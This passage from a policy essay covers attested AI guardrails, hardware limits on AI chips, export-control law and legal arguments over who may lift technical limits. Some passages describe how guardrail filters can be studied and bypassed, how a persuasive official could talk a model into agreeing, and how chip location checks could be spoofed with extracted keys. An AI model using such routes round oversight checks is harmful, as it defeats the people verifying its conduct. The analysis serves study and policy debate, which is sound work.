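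The same check could improve the search system for personal records. The judge, agency and auditor who hold shares of the keys could agree to release records only to a machine running the approved software. That software could encrypt the model's summaries so that only another approved machine could open them, as CORDE does with users' conversations. An official who wanted to search an old summary would then have to make a new request, which the log would record.

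Sealed computing could also help a vendor such as Anthropic enforce a usage policy without reading the Pentagon's prompts. A system like OpenAI's could alert the vendor that a prohibited type of use had probably occurred without revealing the operation. But OpenAI leaves customers to investigate alerts using their own records. If the Pentagon were the customer, it would investigate its own conduct, and the vendor could not check its explanation.

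### Tests and proposals

Researchers have built several parts of such an inspection system. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running a safety test on a model inside sealed hardware and publishing the signed result. This lets the developer keep its model's weights private and the auditor keep its test questions private. Users can then check that the model answering them is the one that passed.

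Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested whether an outsider could confirm that a safety filter had run. They put an AI agent and an openly published filter inside a sealed environment on Amazon's cloud, and the environment signed a statement with each answer. They then altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100, and the check caught every change. Sealing the system made it 34 per cent slower on average and required a machine that cost about 18 times as much to rent as an ordinary one, though still only 19 cents an hour.

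The proof does not improve the filter. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one filter caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and a signed statement would have been just as valid for the 46 per cent it missed. The researchers warn against presenting their method as proof of safety, partly because a dishonest developer can study the published filter and find ways round it.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes sealed computing for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. An agency may want to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model, but applicants still need to know that the model scored everyone by the same rules. Sealed hardware would sign a record linking the original application, the version the model read, the model and rules used,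 and the score. An appeal board could check the record without learning the rules. Zero-knowledge proofs could do the same without requiring trust in a chip maker, but Bicakci considers them too slow for large language models. The design would show that the agency followed its declared procedure, but not that the score was fair.

Verifying an AI agent that takes many steps requires more than one signature. *KNOX* (2026) describes a sealed test environment that signs every model call and every decision to allow or stop an action. It also signs the rules before the run begins, so nobody can loosen them later. These systems are not yet close to routine use in government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that proving to a regulator what an AI chip has run still requires research and development.

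An inspector would also have to know that the agency was not running the same records through another machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could issue receipts for everything they do, so that an inspector could compare the total with the data centre's capacity. This works better for finding secret training of a large model than for finding surveillance, which needs far less computing. If receipts covered 95 per cent of the 720,000 chip-hours available to a centre with 1,000 chips in a 30-day month, 36,000 chip-hours would be unexplained. At 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second on each chip, that is enough to read about 130 billion tokens, more than 700 times the text of the 1,000 people's phone calls in the earlier example.

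Physical access is a more serious problem, since an agency that keeps the machines in its own building is ideally placed to carry out an attack like TEE.fail and forge the statements. Inspectors could copy some of Apple's precautions. Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it with a tamper switch, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. For inspectors to do the same, a government would have to let them into classified buildings, and few agencies are likely to agree unless a statute requires it.

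## Limits built into AI chips

An inspector who checks one sealed machine learns nothing about the other machines an agency may own. Engineers have therefore proposed building limits into the chips, so that every machine made from them has the same limits. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of an AI chip that reports or restricts where the chip is used, who uses it, or what it is used for. US lawmakers want such features mainly to keep American chips out of China. It is less clear whether these features could restrain a government that owns the chips or has power over the company that makes them.

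### Why officials start with chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of those on the open market, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that a small number of allied countries could ensure that all cutting-edge chips contained an agreed feature. Someone would also have to track who owned the chips and, where necessary, inspect them for tampering.

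Large installations are hard to hide. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph its cooling equipment, and the power company knows how much electricity it buys. A cluster of 256 chips needs only about 360 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary office building. Chip controls are therefore better suited to enforcing rules about training the largest models, which takes many thousands of chips, than rules about using a finished model.

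Engineers have proposed four main mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A random number from a server at a known place | The greatest possible distance between server and chip | Nvidia already runs a software version | Servers near every site, and false alarms |
| Expiring licence | A signed file that allows a chip a certain amount of work | The chip runs or stops | Many of the parts exist but need hardening | Lawful work stops if a licence comes late |
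| Cluster limit | A list of the chips that may work together | Fast connections to those chips only | Design stage | Owners cannot freely rearrange or resell chips |
| Work record | Counts of operations, and fingerprints of programs and data | A signed statement of what the chip did | Prototypes and research | Extra hardware, and inspectors to check the records |

### Location checks by signal delay

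A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives t milliseconds after a signal is sent to it, the signal and reply have travelled at most 300t kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 150t kilometres from the sender.

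Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur has bought a chip, and a server in Singapore, about 310 kilometres away, sends it a message and gets a reply in 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres of Singapore. That rules out China's southern island of Hainan and the Chinese mainland, because Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13.3 milliseconds. Light travels more slowly in glass fibre, at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which would put the chip within 500 kilometres. A careful inspector would still use the higher speed, because a smuggler might have a radio link.

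An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answers, but cannot make it seem nearer. A congested network also adds delay. If the same chip took 15 milliseconds to answer, the distance limit would grow to 2,250 kilometres and would no longer exclude Hainan. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest answer, but a slow answer never proves that anyone has moved the chip.

The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from China, so a server there would need an answer in under 0.9 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. A hundred servers at $200 a month each would cost $240,000 a year, roughly the price of one machine with eight advanced AI chips.

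A location check is reliable only if the private key stays in the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key, as the TEE.fail researchers did with keys from sealed processors, could use a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to send the responses expected from a chip in Shenzhen. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering as an open problem, especially when the attacker is a state. If a chip stops responding, the check also can't show whether it was smuggled or is broken.

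### Licences that expire

A chip that needs regular licences stops working if its owner disappears with it. The chip stores the issuer's public key and generates a random number. The issuer signs a licence containing that number, the chip's identity and a computing allowance, and the chip works until it has used up the allowance. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The owner can transfer the licence on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need a network connection.

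Limiting a chip's licence by operations is safer than limiting it by days, because an owner might set the chip's clock back. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ in 30 days of constant work, so a licence for that amount would last a month at full speed and two months at half speed.

In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied licences that a chip would need in order to run, as a feature that might exempt the chip from US export controls. The same month, the think tank CNAS proposed something similar, a security module that would block any chip without current software and, where required, a current licence. Some commercial hardware already needs such licences, but it does not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated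 that leading firms could make it that secure with 18 months to four years of work. In the meantime, makers could add a simple licence through a firmware update (a change to the chip's built-in software), and later make tampering leave permanent marks that an inspector could find.

One flaw in a firmware lock might unlock every chip of the same model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each of which checks the licence itself. If a chip had 4,000 blocks and an attacker needed ten minutes to disable each one, unlocking the chip would take almost 28 days of continuous work, and the attacker would have to start again on the next chip. In the deterrence model above, this prevents the attacker from spreading the cost of a bypass over thousands of uses.

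The design also makes mistakes expensive. If a fault at the issuer stopped 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour, the owners would lose $4.8 million a day, and the hospitals and banks using them would lose their AI services. An issuer could reduce the risk by sending licences early, but a customer with six months of licences could ignore the issuer for that long.

### Limits on linking chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A cluster limit (a "fixed set" in the RAND study) gives each chip fast connections only to a fixed group of others. When two chips connect, each proves its identity with its private key, and they encrypt the link between them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes such encrypted clusters in its designs.

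Limiting how many AI chips can be connected is meant to let customers run models while making it impractical to train the largest ones. A 2023 US order required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100,000 connected chips would reach that total in under 12 days, while a group of 256 would need more than 12 years.

Owners could try to join several groups of chips through the slow connections that remain, and engineers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips. A limit that looks safe when a chip leaves the factory may therefore be too loose a few years later. But a tight limit hurts honest buyers, who cannot replace a broken chip or sell half their cluster without permission.

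### Records of work done

Inspectors could also use signed records, like the receipts described in the previous section, to enforce rules on training. The records would include the number of operations and fingerprints of the program, the data and the finished model. Suppose a treaty required safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a developer declared a run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ but its chips' records added up to 1.2 × 10²⁶, inspectors would know to investigate.

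Inspectors would also need ways to catch a false record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines several that do not depend entirely on the chip. Inspectors could tap the network cables between chips, estimate the amount of computing from power use, or rerun part of a job on a machine they trust and compare the results. Rerunning a small sample can be enough. If a developer divided a training run into 1,000 segments and falsified 50 of them, inspectors who reran 60 at random would have only about a 4 per cent chance of missing every false one. However, AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, depending on the order in which they add the numbers, so inspectors must be able to distinguish rounding differences from falsified results.

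The paper sorts its methods into six layers. One uses features of the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. It finds that states could eventually combine these layers to check on one another, though engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the tools. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, also covers human inspectors and controls on staff alongside cryptography and chips. That seems wise, since a scientist who knows about a secret data centre can report it even if every chip in it produces false data.

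### Flexible guarantees

Each of these mechanisms enforces one kind of rule. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let the rules change after the chip is sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a flexHEG as a chip sealed in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could count operations, check licences, limit the size of a training dataset and prove to an outsider that the chip had followed the rules, without revealing the owner's data.

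Petrie and Aarne consider several designs. A maker could build the supervisor into a new chip or fit a secure enclosure around an existing one. Another design uses the processor that handles the chip's network traffic as a checkpoint for all data entering or leaving the chip. This would require fewer changes to the chip, but the supervisor could monitor only that data. Firmware or ordinary software updates could introduce weaker versions sooner.

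As of 2025, flexHEGs were still only a concept. Their flexibility also creates a risk that fixed limits do not, because whoever signs the updates can use the same channel to install either a new safety rule or a bad rule.

### Nvidia, Beijing and the Chip Security Act

In May 2025 US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. On 31 July, before Congress had voted on the bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back door, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

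Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered both governments in August 2025 in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in off switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. He accepted monitoring software that customers chose to use. His objections are strong against an off switch, because someone who stole control of it could stop every chip at once, but weaker against a location check, which can't stop a chip.

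The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that they could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

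Nvidia's actions soon supported Foster's account. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software uses server data and signal delay to assess whether chips are at their approved sites, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors to check in person. A new compliance chief will answer to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to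 ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

This falls short of a kill switch, because the chips keep working whatever the software finds. But the monitoring is hardly voluntary if customers cannot buy the chips without it. The policy is also likely to miss the worst offenders, because smugglers will not install Nvidia's software. On 3 December, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Still, a chip that never reports from the site where its buyer promised to put it gives inspectors a reason to visit.

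The Chip Security Act has become looser since its introduction. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, up from 180 days in the original. The department could choose between location signals and other methods, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill became law. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, rightly objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow or move chips beforehand. Short-notice inspections would prevent that.

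As of 3 December, Congress had not passed the bill, but senators were considering it and two other chip-security measures for the annual defence bill. That day Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of tougher chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### The legal alternative for rented chips

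Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia. The chips would be where their owner said they were, and the company could use them over the internet. Identifying the customer would require information that only the data centre's accounts contain.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this gap with a legal limit, a rule that it said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing export restrictions (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.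 The law firm adds that the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Buyers with American parent companies can qualify for an exemption, but the seller must report the transaction.

Regulations can easily include a rule about corporate parents, which would be almost impossible to build into a chip. Officials can decide case by case what "significant" means and revise the rule without replacing any hardware. But they depend on data-centre operators to identify their customers, and a Chinese company could rent through a front company whose papers name a different owner. A location check would detect a smuggled chip without relying on paperwork, so the two kinds of limit address different kinds of evasion.

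Legal limits can also encourage technical ones. A CNAS primer (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department promise not to apply new export restrictions to chips with an approved set of security features. Chipmakers would then have a commercial reason to develop the features, and the government would not have to pay for the research.

### Which governments are outside the limits

The Chip Security Act would require mechanisms on chips that companies send to a foreign country or transfer within one, so a US intelligence agency could use chips in Virginia that lack them. The remote-access rule restricts foreign customers, so it too is a limit that the US government sets for others.

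Most technical proposals have a similar gap, because they concern work that needs thousands of chips, and surveillance needs far fewer. In the earlier example, each person's phone calls would be about 6,000 tokens a day. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, a cluster of 256 chips could read 22 billion tokens a day, enough for the calls of 3.7 million people. A limit on cluster size that kept an agency from training a leading model would still let it read a large city's phone calls.

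An expiring licence is the only one of the four mechanisms that could stop such a cluster, because it applies to every chip. The host government should not issue the licences if they are meant to restrain it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions that chips could require cryptographic agreement from several parties before they run.

### A licence that needs three signatures out of five

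Suppose a country hosts 50,000 AI chips that each need a new licence every 90 days. The chips accept a licence only if three of five parties have signed it: the host government, the host country's supreme court, the government of the chip maker's country, a neutral state and an international inspectorate. Secret sharing can divide the signing key among them.

Inspectors then find that the host government has been using the chips to track its critics. The government will sign for itself, so it needs two of the other four. Assume that each of them has a 20 per cent chance of giving in to pressure and signing, independently of the rest. The chance that at least two sign is

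1 − 0.8⁴ − (4 × 0.2 × 0.8³) = 18%.

If the government has filled the supreme court with loyalists, it already has two signatures and needs only one of the remaining three. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. If the chip maker's country is also a dependable ally, the government is certain to get its licence.

Even if enough signers refuse, the chips keep working until their current licences run out, which could take 90 days. Shorter licences would stop abuse sooner, but they would also let any three unfriendly signers threaten the host's economy over an unrelated dispute. A government that foresaw this might refuse to join, or insist on getting a year of licences in advance.

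### Seizing, ordering or replacing the chips

A host government that is refused a licence could send soldiers to take over the data centre, but that would not produce new licences, because the chips do not contain the signing key. Engineers would have to alter the chips. If the lock were in firmware, one flaw might be enough to unlock all 50,000. With the 4,000 embedded blocks described earlier, 100 workstations running constantly would need about 38 years to unlock every chip. But they could unlock 256 chips in about ten weeks, enough for the phone calls of 3.7 million people.

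An easier method for a government with authority over the chip maker is to order the company to issue firmware that accepts a different signature. If the maker alone signs firmware updates, that one order would bypass all five signers. Designers could require three signatures for firmware as well, but the government could still order the company to leave the lock out of its next chip. The US government has the most influence over Nvidia, and the Pentagon has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model without restrictions. Malaysia could give Nvidia orders too, but Nvidia could stop selling there more easily than it could leave the United States.

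The government could also use chips without a lock. China already makes its own AI chips, and every country has older ones that companies sold before anyone required a licence. Domestic chips may be slower, but speed matters much less for surveillance than for training a leading model. If each chip did a fifth of the work, the cluster that read 3.7 million people's calls would need 1,280 chips instead of 256.

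| Host government | Can it order the maker to remove the lock? | Can it use other chips? | What the licence would restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country that imports its chips | No, unless the maker's government helps | Older chips, and whatever other countries will sell it | Large training runs, and some surveillance for a while |
| China | No, for American chips | Yes, its own | Little, except work that needs the best foreign chips |
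| United States | Yes | Yes, new American chips without the lock | Very little without the government's continued consent |

The licence therefore constrains governments most when they can neither make chips nor give orders to a company that does. Those governments might reasonably see it as a way for stronger states to control them. The United States has the least to fear from a refusal, because its companies design most of the world's leading AI chips.

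A powerful government might still agree to be bound if its rivals accepted the same limits. The United States and China could each want proof that the other was not secretly training a dangerous model, and each would have to provide proof in return. CNAS lists enforcing international agreements among the later uses of on-chip mechanisms, and suggests that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough wherever inspectors can visit occasionally. The inspectors would only need to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

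Large violations would be hard to conceal. If three signers refused a licence, the 50,000 chips should stop and the site's power use should fall from about 70 megawatts to almost nothing. If the host had broken the locks, the power company's meters and the heat from the cooling system would show that the chips were still running. Other countries could then refuse to sell replacements, which would gradually hurt a government that imports its chips. None of these measurements would detect the 256 chips processing phone calls in an office building.

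## Who should be able to lift a technical limit

In practice, a chip licence would need named signers, and the host government would object to any list that let outsiders refuse its requests. Its ministers could reasonably ask why a foreign court or an international inspectorate should overrule elected officials. American and British officials have made much the same complaint about encryption, and the Pentagon made it about Anthropic's contract terms. Their critics answer that a limit does not restrain a government that can lift it at will.

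### Barr and "law-free zones"

William Barr, then US attorney general, argued against unbreakable limits in a July 2019 speech. *Attorney General Delivers Address on Encryption at Cybersecurity Conference* (Kannan, 2019) reproduces the text. Barr read the Fourth Amendment as a bargain that guarantees each person a private zone but lets police enter it when a judge finds probable cause. In his view, the public can promise privacy only because it has kept a way in, so encryption that no warrant can open creates "law-free zones". When companies objected to the cost of building access, he replied "Welcome to civil society", arguing that the law already makes firms reduce the harm their products do to others.

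Barr also compared two hypothetical worlds. In one, encryption stops 99 per cent of threats and police get 80 per cent of the access they seek. In the other, it stops 99.5 per cent and police get none. He thought the first was clearly better.

But moving from 99 to 99.5 per cent halves the number of successful attacks. Suppose criminals attempt a million break-ins a year against a messaging service, and police have 1,000 warrants for its users' messages. At the 99 per cent level Barr prefers, police could read messages in 800 investigations, but there would be 5,000 more successful break-ins, or about six for each investigation. Many people would accept that to solve a murder. This assumes, though, that break-ins happen one at a time. If police access depended on a master key to 100 million accounts, and thieves had a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing it, a million people a year would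 lose their privacy on average, or 1,250 for each investigation. Nobody has measured that 1 per cent chance, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

Police would not lose all access either. In one six-month period, Google and Twitter each produced at least some information for about 80 per cent of the requests they received, according to *Developments in the Law* (2018), though this may mean only account details.

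The Fourth Amendment does not fully support Barr's argument. It restricts searches and sets conditions for warrants, but it does not guarantee that a search will succeed, and police with valid warrants have long found that some suspects had burned their letters. Barr's argument about scale is stronger, because few criminals burned every letter, whereas a messaging app now protects all its users' messages by default.

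His argument also favours a vote in Congress over a demand from the Justice Department. When Congress passed CALEA, it left customers' own encryption alone. Barr acknowledged that legislation might be necessary, and he warned companies that a major incident could lead to legislation on worse terms.

### Is a contract term a veto?

Hegseth made a similar argument against Anthropic in February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that the company wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to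 one that wants the "benefits of becoming embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto".

A veto normally stops an act altogether, but Anthropic could withhold only its own product. The court found that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude if it preferred another vendor. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, which suggests that the company's refusal might have set the department back some months without stopping it from using AI. Thayer's complaint has more force when a customer cannot easily leave. If only one company could supply a good enough model, its refusal would come much closer to a real veto.

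The democratic argument for letting the government lift a technical limit is strong when a legislature does so after a public vote, and much weaker when a department claims that power for itself. Emil Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" because it went beyond what Congress had passed, according to Lawfare. But the requirement that vendors accept every lawful use came from Hegseth's January memorandum, not from Congress. Executive branch lawyers are also the first to decide what counts as lawful, and in 2001 they did so in secret.

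### Limits for a state that breaks its own law

*The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) considers the case where the state is the offender. Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, wrote it in response to Snowden's leaks. He told his colleagues that cryptography "rearranges power" and that they could not treat it as a set of neutral puzzles.

He contrasts two accounts of surveillance. In the first, which he attributes to James Comey, then director of the FBI, privacy is a personal good, security is a collective one, and encryption has tipped the balance towards criminals. In the second, which he finds more convincing, surveillance is an instrument of power, privacy is a social good as well as a personal one, and people who expect to be watched stop dissenting.

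Rogaway's best evidence is the FBI's conduct under its director J. Edgar Hoover. The bureau watched people whose activities were rarely illegal, then sabotaged, threatened or blackmailed them. It used surveillance tapes to try to drive Martin Luther King to suicide. Approval from above did not prevent this, since the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, had authorised wiretaps on King in 1963. Activists exposed the wider programme by burgling an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971. Rogaway thinks today's surveillance would lead police straight to the burglars, so nobody would attempt a similar burglary.

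He quotes Snowden, who reworked a line by Thomas Jefferson to ask people to bind officials "by the chains of cryptography" instead of the chains "of the Constitution". Madison also worried that written limits alone would not restrain officials, but his remedy was to set one branch of government against another.

Critics writing on the website of New America, a think tank, called parts of Barr's speech "misleading and misguided", according to Next TV's *Encryption Fans Rip Barr Over Speech*. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "crypto wars"*, describes a recent law article that stresses the "least trusted country problem", the objection that other governments would demand the same access.

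The problem with Rogaway's position is that encryption hinders lawful and lawless governments alike. Encryption that would have hampered Hoover also hampers a detective with a valid warrant. It lets a victim of domestic abuse message her family in secret, but it also protects abusers and traffickers from the police. It can shield officials from scrutiny too, as it might have done for the air strike plans on Signal if nobody had added a journalist by mistake. Rogaway concedes that cryptography can favour the powerful, for example when a film company locks the key inside a customer's own device.

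Rogaway is also suspicious of systems that divide control of the key, like the search system for personal records described earlier. In 2014 Dan Kaufman, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, imagined the government collecting everyone's data in encrypted form. The FISA Court and an agency would each have to use a key to reveal the few people who matched a search. Rogaway called this "utter nonsense", partly because Kaufman had not worked out who would hold which key, and partly because such talk gives political cover to mass collection. The second objection applies even to a design that works. It matters less for tax files, which the state will hold anyway, than for phone records, which it could leave with the companies.

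### Whether code escapes the law

Lessig stressed that governments can change code, though his phrase "code is law" encourages the idea that engineers can build limits no law can reach. The law professor Tim Wu challenged the phrase in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003). He argued that programmers often use code as an alternative to lobbying, to help a group avoid a law it dislikes. He compared them to tax lawyers, who look for gaps between what a law aims at and what it can reach.

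Wu's main example was file sharing. Copyright owners had long relied on a few intermediaries to control copying. Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, kept a central index, so a court could order it to block songs. Its successors had no central index, which left no intermediary to sue. They exploited a gap in enforcement without changing the law, and in 2005 the US Supreme Court narrowed that gap by holding companies liable if they promoted their software for infringement.

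Two cases from cryptocurrency test the idea further. Ethereum is a network of computers that keep copies of the same ledger and run programs on it. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into the DAO, an investment fund that consisted of such a program. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any human description of it. The program paid investors before reducing their balances. On 17 June an attacker's program used this flaw to request another payment each time it was paid, before its balance changed. If the fund owed it 100 units, 30 requests would yield 3,000. The attacker took about 3.6 million units of ether, Ethereum's currency, worth more than $50 million.

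An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed the money as a legitimate reward for using a feature of the code. Most of Ethereum's users disagreed. The fund's rules happened to freeze the money for about four weeks, which gave developers time to write a new version of the ledger that returned it to investors. In an online poll, holders of about 87 per cent of the participating ether supported the change, but they represented only around 5 per cent of all ether. On 20 July most of the network switched. Those who objected kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. A year later the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the fund's tokens had been securities, so federal law had applied to the sale.

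Tornado Cash, a harder case, pools people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot match deposits to withdrawals. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its main programs, after a procedure involving more than 1,000 volunteers. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Fordham Law's *The Crypto Wars and the Future of Financial Privacy* (2023) describes government action against financial-privacy tools as a continuation of the earlier campaign against private encryption.

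In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions statute lets the president block foreigners' property, and the judges held that a program nobody can own, alter or switch off is not property. They left it to Congress to update the statute. The Treasury withdrew the sanctions in March 2025.

The programs therefore fell outside one statute because of its wording, much as Wu would predict. But a Dutch court convicted one of their developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on the other charges. Governments can deter future developers even if they cannot switch off existing programs. That should reassure people who share Barr's fears and worry those who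 share Rogaway's, since an abusive government could prosecute developers too.

### Rules that nobody can disobey

A limit set democratically can still be too rigid. James Grimmelmann argued in *Regulation by Software* (2005) that software differs from both law and physical architecture. It applies fixed rules, with no room for a standard such as "reasonable", and people may be unable to see those rules. Nobody can ignore its decisions, so people can only undo the effects later. It can also fail suddenly. The DAO had all of these problems except hidden rules, because its code was public. A bank clerk would probably have questioned the second identical withdrawal, but the program allowed it.

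Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can consider whether an official's stated reason is plausible. But this brings back the problems of human discretion. A persuasive official might talk the model into agreeing, and someone would need the authority to overrule a mistaken refusal. Deciding who can overrule software therefore becomes more important as the software is given more judgement.

Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, worries that technical controls make people ask what they can do instead of what they ought to do, and leave them fewer chances to do the right thing by choice. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who works with computer scientists, argues in *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) that the rule of law depends on people's ability to disobey a rule and contest it in court. Americans who broke segregation laws helped to end them, and doors that opened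 only for customers the law allowed in would have made that protest impossible.

Government officials have a weaker claim to the freedom to disobey a limit that binds the state, because a government can get a rule changed without breaking it. It has lawyers, ministers and usually a majority in the legislature. But officials have as good a claim as anyone to contest a limit before a judge. A search system that needs a judge's signature allows for that, but end-to-end encryption does not, because no judge can open even one message, however good the reason. This is the soundest part of Barr's complaint, and the objections to his numbers don't affect it.

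### Companies that argue and companies that build

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer, wants law and technology companies to check each other. His article *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) describes how companies such as Apple and Google stand between the government and people's data. They can insist on proper procedure and go to court, campaign to change public opinion, or redesign their products to make surveillance harder. Rozenshtein thinks the lawsuits and campaigns strengthen democratic control, because they bring judges, legislators and voters into decisions that agencies would otherwise make alone. He calls the redesigns "technological unilateralism" and thinks they undermine democratic control when they stop the government from using its lawful powers.

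The San Bernardino case makes that distinction hard to apply. Apple fought in court, which is the kind of resistance Rozenshtein praises, but the case arose only because Apple had designed the phone to resist passcode guessing. Otherwise, the FBI would have opened the phone without a public argument. Companies may need to make some design decisions unilaterally before there is anything to litigate.

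Rozenshtein (2019), in *Wicked Crypto*, is more cautious about easy answers. He borrows the term "wicked problem" from public policy, where it means a problem with disputed goals, uncertain facts and no final solution. He accepts that a system is more secure without special access, but also that encryption seriously impedes investigations, particularly by state and local police. He suggests concentrating on imperfect remedies such as lawful hacking. A summary of his recommendations, the Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Think about Access by Law Enforcement to Encrypted Electronic Data*, advises officials not to seek court orders for back doors, so in practice his position is quite different from Barr's.

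Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, applies the same reasoning to AI. He writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose the jet's missions. He also thinks Anthropic may refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, and that the Pentagon may then buy elsewhere but not punish the company. He filed a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the D.C. Circuit docket. He wants Congress to write the rules. That gives little guidance for years when Congress does nothing, and he admits he does not trust the current administration to stay within even the loose limits of existing law.

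These arguments mix three disagreements that depend on different evidence: who has the right to set a limit, how to weigh irreversible errors, and whether it matters that a company set the limit rather than a legislature.

### Who has the right to decide

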